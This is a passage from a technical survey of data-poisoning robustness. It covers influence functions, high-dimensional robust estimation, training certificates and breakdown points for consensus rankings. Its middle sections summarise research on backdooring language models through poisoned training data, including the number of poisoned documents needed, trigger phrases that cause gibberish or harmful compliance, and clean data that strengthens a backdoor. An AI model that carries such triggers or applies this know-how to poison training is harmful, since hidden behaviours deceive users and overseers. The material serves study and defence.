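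Much of the error comes from approximating the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) computed it exactly by differentiating through every training step, with the random initialisation and data order held fixed. To test the predictions, they removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while the standard approximations did no better than chance. For an image classifier it was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the standard approximations. The predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because they are still linear. For each test example, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

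These results have not carried over to long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the same method to the full training run of a language model with 86 million parameters. The calculation overflowed, and after a correction the rank correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 training steps in a model with 152 million parameters. But even when a ranking of blocks of data was accurate for one run, its correlation with the ranking from a run with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser was at most 0.09. An analyst who knows which data mattered in one run may therefore know very little about which data would matter if they trained the model again.

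In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether approximate methods at least single out relevant examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact. For test sentences that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", it was at most 30%, although a plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For a fact such as the capital of France, they might mention Paris but not France. These results suggest that the methods can help locate relevant training examples, but a low score does not rule an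 example out.

### Groups of poisoned points

Poisoners usually plant more than one point. The standard estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, which ignores how they interact. Removing the 6 from 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes the mean by −0.5, but the influence formula predicts −0.4, because it uses the curvature from all five points when only four remain. Removing both the 5 and the 6 changes the mean by −1, but the sum of their predicted changes is only −0.6.

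The error can be much larger for coordinated points. Suppose we fit a regression line through the origin to 100 honest points at x = 1, y = 0, so its slope is 0. A poisoner then adds ten copies of the point x = 10, y = 10, which raises the slope to 0.91. Removing all ten would bring it back to 0, but their influences add up to only 0.083, less than a tenth of the true effect. Each copy has little influence because the other nine keep the line close to that point.

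In this example each planted point still has ten times the influence of an honest one, so ranking the points by influence would expose the attack even though the predicted size of its effect is wrong. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in real data, after removing groups of similar points, from 0.25% to 25% of the training set, from logistic regression models on five datasets. The summed influences usually underestimated the true effects, but their rank correlation with those effects was 0.89 to 0.99. The paper also constructs counterexamples, so the pattern is not guaranteed to hold when someone chooses the points deliberately.

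Underestimation is worst when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) explains that a point's influence in such models depends on all the other training points. It also suggests that the most influential points tend to lie near the boundary between classes, so they may not look like outliers.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects part of the error by dividing each point's influence by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, its share of the curvature. For the 6 in the five-number example, h is 1/5, so the correction turns −0.4 into −0.5, the exact value. In tests on image, text and audio data, the rescaled sums tracked the true effects of removing up to 5% of the data much more closely than the ordinary sums did. In a dataset of cats and dogs, the ordinary sums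 put the groups of removed points in the wrong order. Rescaling also gave a better estimate of the damage from a single mislabelled image planted in the training set.

However, rescaling treats each point separately, and the accuracy guarantee requires different points to contribute curvature in nearly unrelated directions, which identical copies do not. For the ten planted points above, the rescaled sum is 0.091, still a tenth of the true effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

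In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for every pair of points in a group, which is positive when the two push the model in similar directions. They used it to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 over seven tasks, below the 63.0 from choosing at random, because many of the chosen examples were redundant. With the pairwise term, the average was 66.9. The term corrects how the loss responds to a change in the parameters, but the method still uses the ordinary estimate of that change, so it would not alter the predicted slope in the ten-copy example. An exact answer there requires recomputing the curvature without the whole group, which a defender can do only after deciding which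 points belong to it.

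## Poisoning defences in many dimensions and in trained models

In many dimensions, an estimator can have a breakdown point of one half and still be badly wrong. For example, the coordinatewise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, breaks down only if the median of some coordinate does, so its breakdown point is one half in any number of dimensions. But its error can grow with the number of dimensions. Suppose the clean data are normal with variance 1 in every direction. With 10% contamination, an adversary who plants points far out in every coordinate at once shifts each median by 0.14, the largest shift possible in one dimension at that level of contamination. By Pythagoras's theorem, the estimate is then 0.14√d from the true mean, where d is the number of dimensions. The error is 1.4 for d = 100 and 14 for d = 10,000.

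In general the error is of order ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can have an error of the same order.

The Tukey median avoids this growth. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. In Huber's model the true centre of normal data has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2, because every hyperplane through it leaves half of the clean data on each side. For a point at distance r from the centre, some hyperplane leaves only a share 1 − Φ(r) of the clean data on the far side. Even if all the planted points lie there too, the point can be the deepest only if

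(1 − ε)(1 − Φ(r)) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2.

For ε = 10% this means r ≤ 0.28, whatever d is. At ε = 1/3 the condition holds for every r, and the Tukey median does break down at that level in two or more dimensions. So the Tukey median has the lower breakdown point, but at 10% contamination in 10,000 dimensions its worst error is about fifty times smaller. However, finding the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, and according to Diakonikolas and Kane the known shortcuts get worse as the dimension grows.

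### The spectral filter

Before 2016, the error of every known efficient method for this problem grew with the dimension. A paper by Lai, Rao and Vempala changed that, as did *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), which introduced the spectral filter.

Removing the points that lie far from the rest is not enough to stop poisoning in high dimensions. In d = 10,000 dimensions, a typical clean point is about √d = 100 from the mean, because it deviates by about 1 in each coordinate. An adversary can plant 10% of the points at distance 100, all in the same direction, and shift the mean by 10 without any planted point being unusually far away.

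As a group, however, the planted points stand out because they raise the variance. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of the points must lie δ/ε away in that direction on average, which adds about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance along the planted direction rises from 1 to about 900. Planted points scattered in random directions would not raise it much, but their effects on the mean would largely cancel. A defence can therefore ignore planted points unless they shift the mean in the same direction.

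One version of the filter, from Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the data, and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is close to 1, return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and set all but the εn highest scores to zero.
4. Remove each point with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

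In the example, the mean is at 10 along the planted direction, the planted points are at 100 and the clean points are near 0. A planted point has a score of 8,100 and a typical clean point has a score of about 100, so the first round removes all the planted points.

When the planted and clean points overlap, the filter also removes clean points. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that while the variance is too large, planted points hold at least half of the total score, so each round removes at least as many planted points as clean ones on average. Every round removes the highest-scoring point, so the filter must eventually stop. With probability at least 2/3, it removes at most a small multiple of εn clean points in total, and the mean of the remaining points is accurate.

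For normal data with known covariance, the error is of order

ε√(log(1/ε)),

given a sample of order d/ε². The dimension affects how much data the filter needs, but not the error. The logarithm comes from the adversary's power to delete points under strong contamination. Deleting the top 10% of normal data lowers the mean by 0.195 standard deviations and reduces the variance, so the filter has nothing to detect. Against Huber's adversary, who cannot delete, a more elaborate filter achieves an error of order ε, the best possible. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε, which no method can improve on. For strong contamination of normal data, there is evidence that removing the logarithm would take more than polynomial time. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, count robust estimation among the fields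 with such gaps between what the data allow and what known algorithms can compute.

Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm also uses the link between variance and harm. After removing extreme outliers, it finds the half of the directions with the least variance, where the ordinary mean must be nearly right. It keeps the mean in those directions, projects the data onto the other half and repeats. Its error is larger than the filter's by a factor of order √(log d).

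Both methods require an assumption about the clean data, such as a limit on its variance, because otherwise nobody could tell a variance inflated by poisoning from a naturally large one. Researchers have since adapted the filter to rankings.

### From robust means to robust training

Training usually follows the average gradient of the loss over the examples, and a single example can control an average. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that in linear regression, an adversary can make any chosen parameters θ minimise the training loss by planting one point. At θ, a point (x, y) contributes the gradient (θ·x − y)x, so for any vector g, the point x = g, y = θ·g − 1 contributes g. The adversary chooses g to cancel the sum of the honest gradients at θ.

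The natural defence is to replace the average gradient with a robust estimate of the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that any efficient robust mean estimator can be used almost as a black box for any task of minimising an expected loss. The gradients are then treated as the data points, and the dimension d is the number of parameters.

Sever, an algorithm published in 2018, applies the filter less often. It trains a model normally, computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It then removes examples whose gradients are far from the mean in that direction and retrains, repeating the process until the filter finds nothing more to remove. On a spam dataset with 1% poisoned examples, Sever had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler defences and 3% without poisoning.

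Robust aggregation takes a lot of computation for large models. Modern networks' gradients typically have more than 2³⁰ (about a billion) dimensions, according to *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025). In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) showed that aggregators with dimension-independent guarantees can lose them in their practical versions.

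### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. In 2017 Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derived one for a defender who discards every point outside some acceptable set F and then minimises the training loss. Suppose the adversary adds εn points to n clean ones. Write L_c(θ) for the average loss on the clean data, L_p(θ) for the average loss on the planted points and θ̂ for the trained parameters. Losses are never negative, so

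L_c(θ̂) ≤ L_c(θ̂) + εL_p(θ̂) ≤ min over θ of [L_c(θ) + ε · max over z in F of L(z, θ)].

The second inequality holds because θ̂ minimises the middle expression, and no planted point that survives the screening can have a higher loss than the worst point in F. The right-hand side does not depend on the attack, and a defender can compute it for convex losses. For two image datasets the bound guaranteed little damage, but on a set of film reviews an actual attack with 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

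Later certificates cover more complex models. One family of defences splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote. Each planted point lands in a single part and can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models choose one answer and 30 choose another, an adversary needs at least 20 planted points to produce a tie. The guarantee is expressed as a number of planted points rather than a fraction of the dataset.

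*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to generated text. It certifies how many training points an adversary must corrupt to change any token of an answer, or to produce a particular harmful answer. Against an adversary who could poison up to nine points, it ruled out the specified harmful output in over 90% of cases, for outputs of more than 20 tokens. It also certified an agent's choice of tools with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. The drawback is that every answer requires running many models when the system is in use.

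Another family of methods analyses the training process, computing after each step a region that must contain every set of parameters the adversary could have brought about. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides certificates for gradient-based training against an adversary who knows the architecture, the data and the starting parameters. Because the regions are larger than necessary, such methods may fail to certify a safe model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this problem by encoding the whole training run as one optimisation problem, for a fixed starting point and data order. It presents its method as the first to certify a model if and only if no attack within the budget can succeed, and describes certification against poisoning as under-explored compared with certification against altered inputs.

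### Model size and robust aggregation

Most of these guarantees take the poisoned fraction ε as the adversary's budget. Hoang's main theorem keeps that budget but shows that the fraction a defence can tolerate may shrink as the model grows. It concerns linear and logistic regression with d parameters, H honest points and P poisoned ones, trained with either the geometric median of the gradients or a clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging. If

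d ≥ 169H²/P²,

then with high probability the adversary can make training come to rest at any parameters they choose.

To attack the geometric median, the adversary draws inputs that look just like honest ones and labels them with the target model's predictions. These points have zero gradient at the target parameters. The geometric median responds only to the direction of each gradient, so every honest point pulls away from zero with a force of 1, and the P planted points can resist a total pull of up to P. In many dimensions, the honest gradients point in nearly unrelated directions, and their combined pull is at most about 13H/√d. The attack succeeds if this is no more than P, which rearranges to the condition above.

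With one poisoned point for every hundred honest ones, the limit is 1.7 million parameters. With a billion parameters, a poisoned share of 0.04% would be enough. The theorem assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in any direction and that there are at least 6,272 · d · ln d of them, which is about 150 billion for 1.7 million parameters. It is therefore a better guide to how the danger scales than to the safe number of parameters for an actual dataset.

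The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, so no minority of planted gradients can move it arbitrarily far. The trained model can still end up anywhere, because a modest error at every step is enough to stop training in the wrong place. This happens when the same ε√d error is larger than the honest gradient that should have moved the model.

The theorem does not cover the spectral filter, and Hoang leaves open whether it extends to all robust aggregators. For linear regression with normal inputs, the filter should resist this attack. If the target is a distance Δ from the true parameters, the average honest gradient at the target has length Δ, and the variance of the gradients is at most 2Δ² in any direction. When ε is small, an aggregator with an error of order √ε times the standard deviation would therefore still return a clearly non-zero gradient, however many parameters the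 model has.

Hoang's experiments used two other aggregators, the coordinatewise median and a coordinatewise trimmed mean. Two poisoned points among 5,000 honest ones seriously damaged a linear regression trained with the trimmed mean. On two standard image datasets, with at most 1% poisoning, adding parameters to a linear classifier at first improved its performance and then ruined it. In the synthetic tests, the best model size fell as the number of poisoned points rose. The simulated adversary injected harmful gradients directly, which is equivalent to injecting data only if the inputs are unrestricted. For neural networks, Hoang offers only informal arguments.

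### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, questioned measuring poison as a fraction of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, except that some of the smaller models received half or double that amount to separate the effect of data from that of size. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

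The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger also took nearly the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

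Unlike a statistical functional, a trained model depends on more than the proportions in its data, because a larger dataset also means more training steps. A twentyfold dilution of the poison therefore need not weaken the attack. The type of damage also matters. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence about what should follow it, and all the documents that do contain it are poisoned, however large the corpus is. Similarly, honest points at x = 0 do not protect the slope of a line through the origin. A backdoor barely affects the average error on clean data, so guarantees about that error can still hold, but a certificate of this kind, such as that of Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, offers little protection against backdoors.

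The corrupted fraction ε does seem to be a useful measure for average quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and compared them with clean models. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly proportional to a power of ε. Ordinary smooth estimation theory predicts a power of 2, because the parameters move by an amount proportional to ε and the loss is flat at its minimum. The measured powers were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because real data contain many rare but informative examples, which the smooth theory leaves out.

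Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation for the small number of documents. They solved a simple model in which the adversary adds a trigger to a fraction of the data. If the network's features are frozen, cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the network learns its features from the data, the trigger need only be about three times as strong, because the network can learn to detect it. The required strength still depends on the fraction, so the model makes a near-constant number of documents more plausible but does not derive it.

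The number of poisoned documents needed may also depend on what the adversary wants the model to learn. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder target behaviour in a model with 4 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 20% of prompts when the poisoned share was 0.1%, but on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as sufficed for gibberish.

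### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can even help the adversary. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for one came from a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

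Training on the poisoned lists alone for equally long still produced no German, so extra training steps do not explain the change. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, gave a rate of at most 4%. In a training set of fixed size, the rate was zero when no lists were poisoned, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were, and fell to zero when all were.

The pattern also appeared in tasks without a teacher model. In one, the model learned outdated bird names and began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. In another, a small image classifier learned to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7 if they had a white patch in one corner, and the test was whether it would do the same with other digits.

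| Task | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Digits | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The clean data must provide a contrast. For the digits, the useful examples were the same digits from 0 to 4, unpatched and correctly labelled. Adding the same number of other digits instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

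Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression on two features, the task and the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so the model cannot tell which one goes with German. Regularisation, which penalises large changes to the model, favours the task because it is the more prominent feature. But German then fails to appear in ordinary conversation, where the trigger may occur but the task does not. Clean examples show the task without German and leave the trigger as the only explanation. The share of the trait that carries over to conversation is

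L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how similar their tasks are. The constants a and c express how strongly regularisation resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same task. The formula does not explain every result. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

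These findings are consistent with the maximum-bias curve, which never falls as ε rises. The curve assumes the best attack at each budget, and an adversary with a larger budget can always use part of it to plant clean examples. Clarke and colleagues instead fixed one set of poisoned examples and varied the data around it. Their result undermines the shortcut of testing a suspicious batch of data on its own and accepting it if nothing happens. It is also a more extreme case of the interaction between training points that makes influence estimates unreliable for groups.

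The results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuning sets always included as many refused harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples. The contrast between requests with and without the trigger was present from the start, so more clean data could add little. Neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned examples is enough alone to describe the attacker's budget. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor, and further clean data weakened the attack again when the poisoned fraction was so low that a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. In preference training, a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr found no universal backdoor below a poisoned fraction of about 5%.

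## Why the two concepts do not carry over directly to permutations

The breakdown point applies to estimates that can move infinitely far, and the influence function to estimates that can move in infinitesimal steps. A strict consensus ranking of m items can do neither, because it has only m! possible values. Its largest possible change is a complete reversal, and the smallest is a swap of two neighbouring items, which for ten items is a normalised Kendall tau distance of 1/45.

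### No infinity to reach

Because Kendall tau distance never exceeds 1, the usual definition gives every consensus rule a breakdown point of 1, even one that ignores the ballots and lists the items alphabetically. Xuming He (2005), in his discussion of *Breakdown and Groups*, wrote that his first reaction to a reported breakdown point of 1 tends to be that the notion may not be appropriate for the problem.

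Breakdown could instead be defined by the largest possible distance rather than infinity. David Tyler (2005), also discussing *Breakdown and Groups*, considered this for the first principal component, the direction in which data vary most. A direction cannot go to infinity, so he counted it as broken when contamination makes it perpendicular to the original. For rankings, the equivalent is a complete reversal. In the example where 51 voters submit ABC and 49 submit BAC, reversing the Kemeny ranking requires changing about half of the ballots, because every voter puts C last. But changing two ballots is enough to put B first instead of A, and a measure based on complete reversal would not reflect this change.

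The opposite fix is to count any change at all as breakdown. This gives 0.01 for the same example, but it treats swapping A and B as just as bad as reversing the ranking. Goibert and colleagues conclude that neither extreme is enough, and use a breakdown function that covers every distance in between.

### Influence on the scores and on the order

The average of several rankings is usually not a ranking, so the mean, the trimmed mean and Huber's estimator have no direct counterpart. Le Caillec and colleagues describe in general terms how many voting rules avoid this problem. Each rule turns every voter's ranking into a vector of numbers, averages the vectors, converts the average into scores and sorts the items by score. For Borda, the vector lists the items' ranks. For Copeland, it has one entry per pair of items, which is 1 or 0 depending on which item the voter prefers.

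Borda's average ranks are ordinary means, so the influence of a ballot σ on the average rank of item i, written E σ(i), is

σ(i) − E σ(i).

Both terms lie between 1 and m, so the influence is at most m − 1 in absolute value. A Huber adversary who controls a fraction ε of the ballots can therefore shift an average rank by at most ε(m − 1).

This limit on the scores does not protect the order, because two items change places once the gap between their average ranks closes, and that gap can be arbitrarily small. In the 51/49 example, the average ranks of A and B are 1.49 and 1.51. For each possible ballot, the table lists its influence on the three average ranks and the share of planted ballots of that type that would tie A and B.

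| Planted ballot | Influence on A | Influence on B | Influence on C | Share that ties A and B, Borda | Share that ties A and B, Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | none | none |
| ACB | −0.49 | 1.49 | −1 | none | none |
| BAC | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | 1.96% | 1.96% |
| BCA | 1.51 | −0.51 | −1 | 0.99% | 1.96% |
| CAB | 0.51 | 1.49 | −2 | none | none |
| CBA | 1.51 | 0.49 | −2 | 1.96% | 1.96% |

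The most harmful ballot for Borda is BCA. It places C between B and A, which puts B two ranks ahead of A instead of one, so adding one BCA ballot to the original 100 is enough for a tie. Kemeny counts only which item is higher, so a tie takes two added ballots. The difference grows with the number of items m, because a planted ballot can put B first and A last, m − 1 ranks apart.

Bassett and Persky (1999), in *Robust Voting*, proposed ordering items by their median rank instead of Borda's mean rank. In the example, ranking A last (BCA) then counts no more against A than ranking it second (BAC), and a tie again takes two added ballots. However, the median's high breakdown point does not help in a contest this close.

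Le Caillec and colleagues measure closeness with a stability radius, the distance that the average vector can move in any direction without changing the order. For Borda, this is the smallest gap between two average ranks divided by √2, or about 0.014 in the example. It guarantees that BCA ballots are harmless up to a share of 0.75%. The true threshold is 0.99%, because BCA ballots do not push the average towards a tie by the shortest route. The radius was meant for errors in their "gossip" algorithm, not for attacks. In this algorithm, computers in a network repeatedly average their vectors with those of their neighbours, and each has a slightly wrong average until they finish. The bound on the resulting ranking error is inversely proportional to the square of the radius, so close contests need more rounds of averaging.

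The order itself has a much less useful influence function than the scores. Suppose the average distance of the Kemeny ranking is smaller than a rival's by g, and a planted ballot is closer to the rival than to the Kemeny ranking by b. After a share t of the probability moves to that ballot, the Kemeny ranking's lead is

(1 − t)g − tb.

If g is positive, this stays positive for every sufficiently small t. There are only finitely many rivals, so for small enough t the Kemeny ranking does not change, and its influence function is zero for every ballot. In the example, g is 0.0067 for the rival BAC, and b is 1/3 for a planted BAC ballot, so the ranking does not change until t reaches 1.96%. The gross-error sensitivity γ* is also zero, so the approximation εγ* predicts no change at any level of contamination, which is correct at 1% but wrong at 2%.

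At a tie, the influence function has no finite value. Suppose 50 voters submit ABC, 50 submit BAC, and the rule breaks ties alphabetically, which gives ABC. Adding any positive share t of BAC ballots changes the result to BAC, a distance of 1/3. The ratio (1/3)/t grows without limit as t shrinks to zero.

The median of a finite dataset has the same problem. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stays at 3 when a very small share of the weight moves to the 10. Statisticians derive the useful formula for the median's influence from the continuous distribution behind the data, which has some probability arbitrarily close to the median on either side. This solution is not available for rankings because the distribution behind a set of ballots is itself discrete. This flatness also makes it harder to find the worst attack by following a gradient, and Goibert and colleagues had to design their algorithm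 around it.

### Relabelling the items

On the real line, no translation-equivariant estimator has a breakdown point above one half. For rankings, the natural counterpart of translation is relabeling the items. If every voter swaps A and B, the consensus ranking should change only by swapping A and B. Voting theorists call this property neutrality. Kemeny, Borda and Copeland have it when there are no ties, but the alphabetical rule does not.

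The main theorem of Davies and Gather gives no bound for neutral rules, because it requires a transformation that pushes every estimate infinitely far when applied repeatedly. No relabelling of a finite list can do this, since repeating it eventually restores the original names. Exchanging A and B, for example, restores them after two applications.

Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and Groups"*, took up a suggestion of Tyler's and defined breakdown without any reference to distance between estimates. An estimate breaks down when it becomes undefined:

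ε*(T, P) = inf{ε > 0 : d(P, Q) < ε for some Q at which T is undefined}.

Their example is the average direction of points on a circle. If the points are spread evenly, rotating the circle leaves the distribution unchanged, so an equivariant rule cannot pick one direction over another. The breakdown point is therefore at most the distance from P to the nearest distribution with such a symmetry. It is low for widely scattered directions and can approach one half for concentrated ones.

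If k repetitions of a transformation g return every point to its starting position, averaging P with its k − 1 transformed copies gives a symmetric distribution, meaning one that g leaves unchanged. This average contains a share 1/k of the original P, so its distance from P is at most (k − 1)/k. For a 180-degree rotation of the circle, k = 2 and the bound is one half.

The argument as Davies and Gather state it has a gap. They require g to change some estimates, but the contradiction arises only if g changes every estimate. For example, reflecting numbers about zero leaves the estimate 0 unchanged, so a distribution symmetric about zero can still have a well-defined mean. Relabelling meets the stricter condition because exchanging two items changes every strict ranking.

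Davies and Gather do not discuss rankings, but a bound for them follows in a few steps. Let P′ be the distribution that results from exchanging items i and j on every ballot, and let Q be the average of P and P′. Exchanging i and j leaves Q unchanged, so a neutral rule would have to return a ranking that the exchange also leaves unchanged. No strict ranking has that property, since one of the two items must be above the other. Every neutral rule that returns strict rankings is therefore undefined at Q, and

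ε*(T, P) ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ · TV(P, P′).

No other distribution with the same symmetry is closer to P. Any such distribution is equally far from P and P′, so by the triangle inequality its distance from each is at least half the distance between them. An analyst can compute this swap bound for every pair of items and take the smallest.

In the 51/49 example, exchanging A and B produces 49 ABC ballots and 51 BAC ballots. The total variation distance between the original and exchanged distributions is 0.02, so the bound is 0.01. This bound applies to Kemeny, Borda, Copeland, median ranks and any other neutral rule that always returns a strict order. The bound for either of the other two pairs is 0.5, because exchanging C with A or B produces ballots that nobody cast.

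An adversary whose budget slightly exceeds the bound can force the rule to give a different answer, not just make it undefined. This adversary can reach a distribution just past the midpoint between P and P′, or the matching one just before it. Exchanging i and j turns each of these distributions into the other, so a neutral rule must rank i above j for one and j above i for the other. One of those results disagrees with the original. The same argument gives the limit of one half for translations.

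Real elections must name a winner even when the ballots are symmetric, so they use information from outside the ballots, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves that no neutral rule can always return a strict order if some relabelling of tied items leaves at least one possible input unchanged, which makes outside information unavoidable.

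Certain numbers of voters make exact symmetry impossible. *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) gives the classic condition for a rule that treats all voters alike and all items alike, and always returns a single strict ranking. Such a rule exists if and only if the number of voters shares no factor greater than 1 with m!, where m is the number of items. For three items, m! is 6, so 101 voters satisfy the condition and 100 do not. Even when such a rule exists, changing one ballot can change its result. If 51 voters submit ABC and 50 submit BAC, changing one ABC ballot to BAC produces the same dataset with A and B exchanged, so the rule must also exchange A and B in its ranking.

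Symmetries other than exchanging two items can also limit the breakdown point. Suppose 102 voters submit 36 ABC, 33 BCA and 33 CAB ballots. Exchanging any two items gives rankings that nobody submitted, so the swap bound is 0.5 for every pair. But changing two of the ABC ballots, one to BCA and one to CAB, leaves 34 of each. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves this Condorcet cycle unchanged, so a neutral rule cannot return a strict ranking. The breakdown point is therefore at most 2/102, or about 0.02. Feys uses the same cycle as an example in which the ballots give no basis for distinguishing the candidates, even though each pairwise majority is clear.

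Symmetry gives only an upper limit, and a particular rule can fall far below it. In the earlier example of 21 voters, in which Kemeny gives CBDA, the smallest swap bound is 0.36, for B and C. But C beats B by only 11 votes to 10. If one voter, less than 5% of the data, changes their ballot from CBDA to BCDA, the majority reverses and the Kemeny ranking becomes BCDA. The bound compares complete ballots, which differ greatly in how they treat B and C, while Kemeny uses only the pairwise shares.

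A similar argument limits how well a rule can resist large changes. Suppose that reversing every ballot reverses the result, as it does for Kemeny and Borda, and let P′ be the reversed distribution. The two distributions on either side of the midpoint between P and P′ then give results that are reversals of each other. These results are at distance 1, so at least one of them is at least 1/2 away from the original result. In the 51/49 example, this requires a budget just above one half.

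All these limits depend on requiring the output to be a strict order. Tyler noted that if "undefined" counts as a legitimate answer, a rule that always gives it is equivariant and never breaks down. The counterpart for rankings is a rule that declares all items tied whatever the ballots contain.

### Other definitions for bounded and discrete estimates

With only two items, each ballot is a single yes-or-no observation, and the number of voters who prefer A follows a binomial model. Ruckstuhl and Welsh (2001), in *Robust fitting of the binomial model*, found that standard robustness theory gives surprising results for this model because both the data and the parameter are bounded. The maximum likelihood estimator is already quite robust. When each observation is a single trial, this estimator is the share of successes, and no alternative improves on it. Alternatives can do better when each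 observation counts the successes in several trials, plausibly because an observation can then look out of place, as ten successes in ten trials would if the other observations had one or two.

Davies and Gather cite this work as showing that a breakdown point of 1 is attainable for the binomial, even among estimators that respect the exchange of success and failure. That exchange turns an estimated probability p into 1 − p and leaves ½ unchanged, so symmetric data can have the estimate ½ and the definability argument does not apply. The approach of Ruckstuhl and Welsh reflects that one voter among N can shift a share by at most 1/N, but it does not distinguish small shifts that change who is ahead, such as from 0.51 to 0.49, from those that don't. With two items, the swap bound for a change in who is ahead is |p − ½|, and simple majority rule attains it.

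Genton and Lucas (2003), in *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations*, ask instead whether a contaminated estimate still carries information about the clean data. They were motivated by time series in which each value is θ times the previous one plus noise, with θ between −1 and 1. Replacing one value with an arbitrarily large number drives the least-squares estimate of θ to zero. Zero is in the middle of the permitted range, so this failure would not count as breakdown under a definition that requires the estimate to reach the edge. Rankings have no edge at all, since any order of the items could be a legitimate result.

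Under Genton and Lucas's original definition, an estimator has broken down if it can take only finitely many values. A consensus ranking of m items can take at most m! values, so it would count as broken down before any contamination. In their 2005 discussion of *Breakdown and Groups*, Genton and Lucas revised the definition to use the size of the set of values that remain possible, usually measured as a length or volume. They acknowledged that a discrete and finite set would need another measure, but did not choose one.

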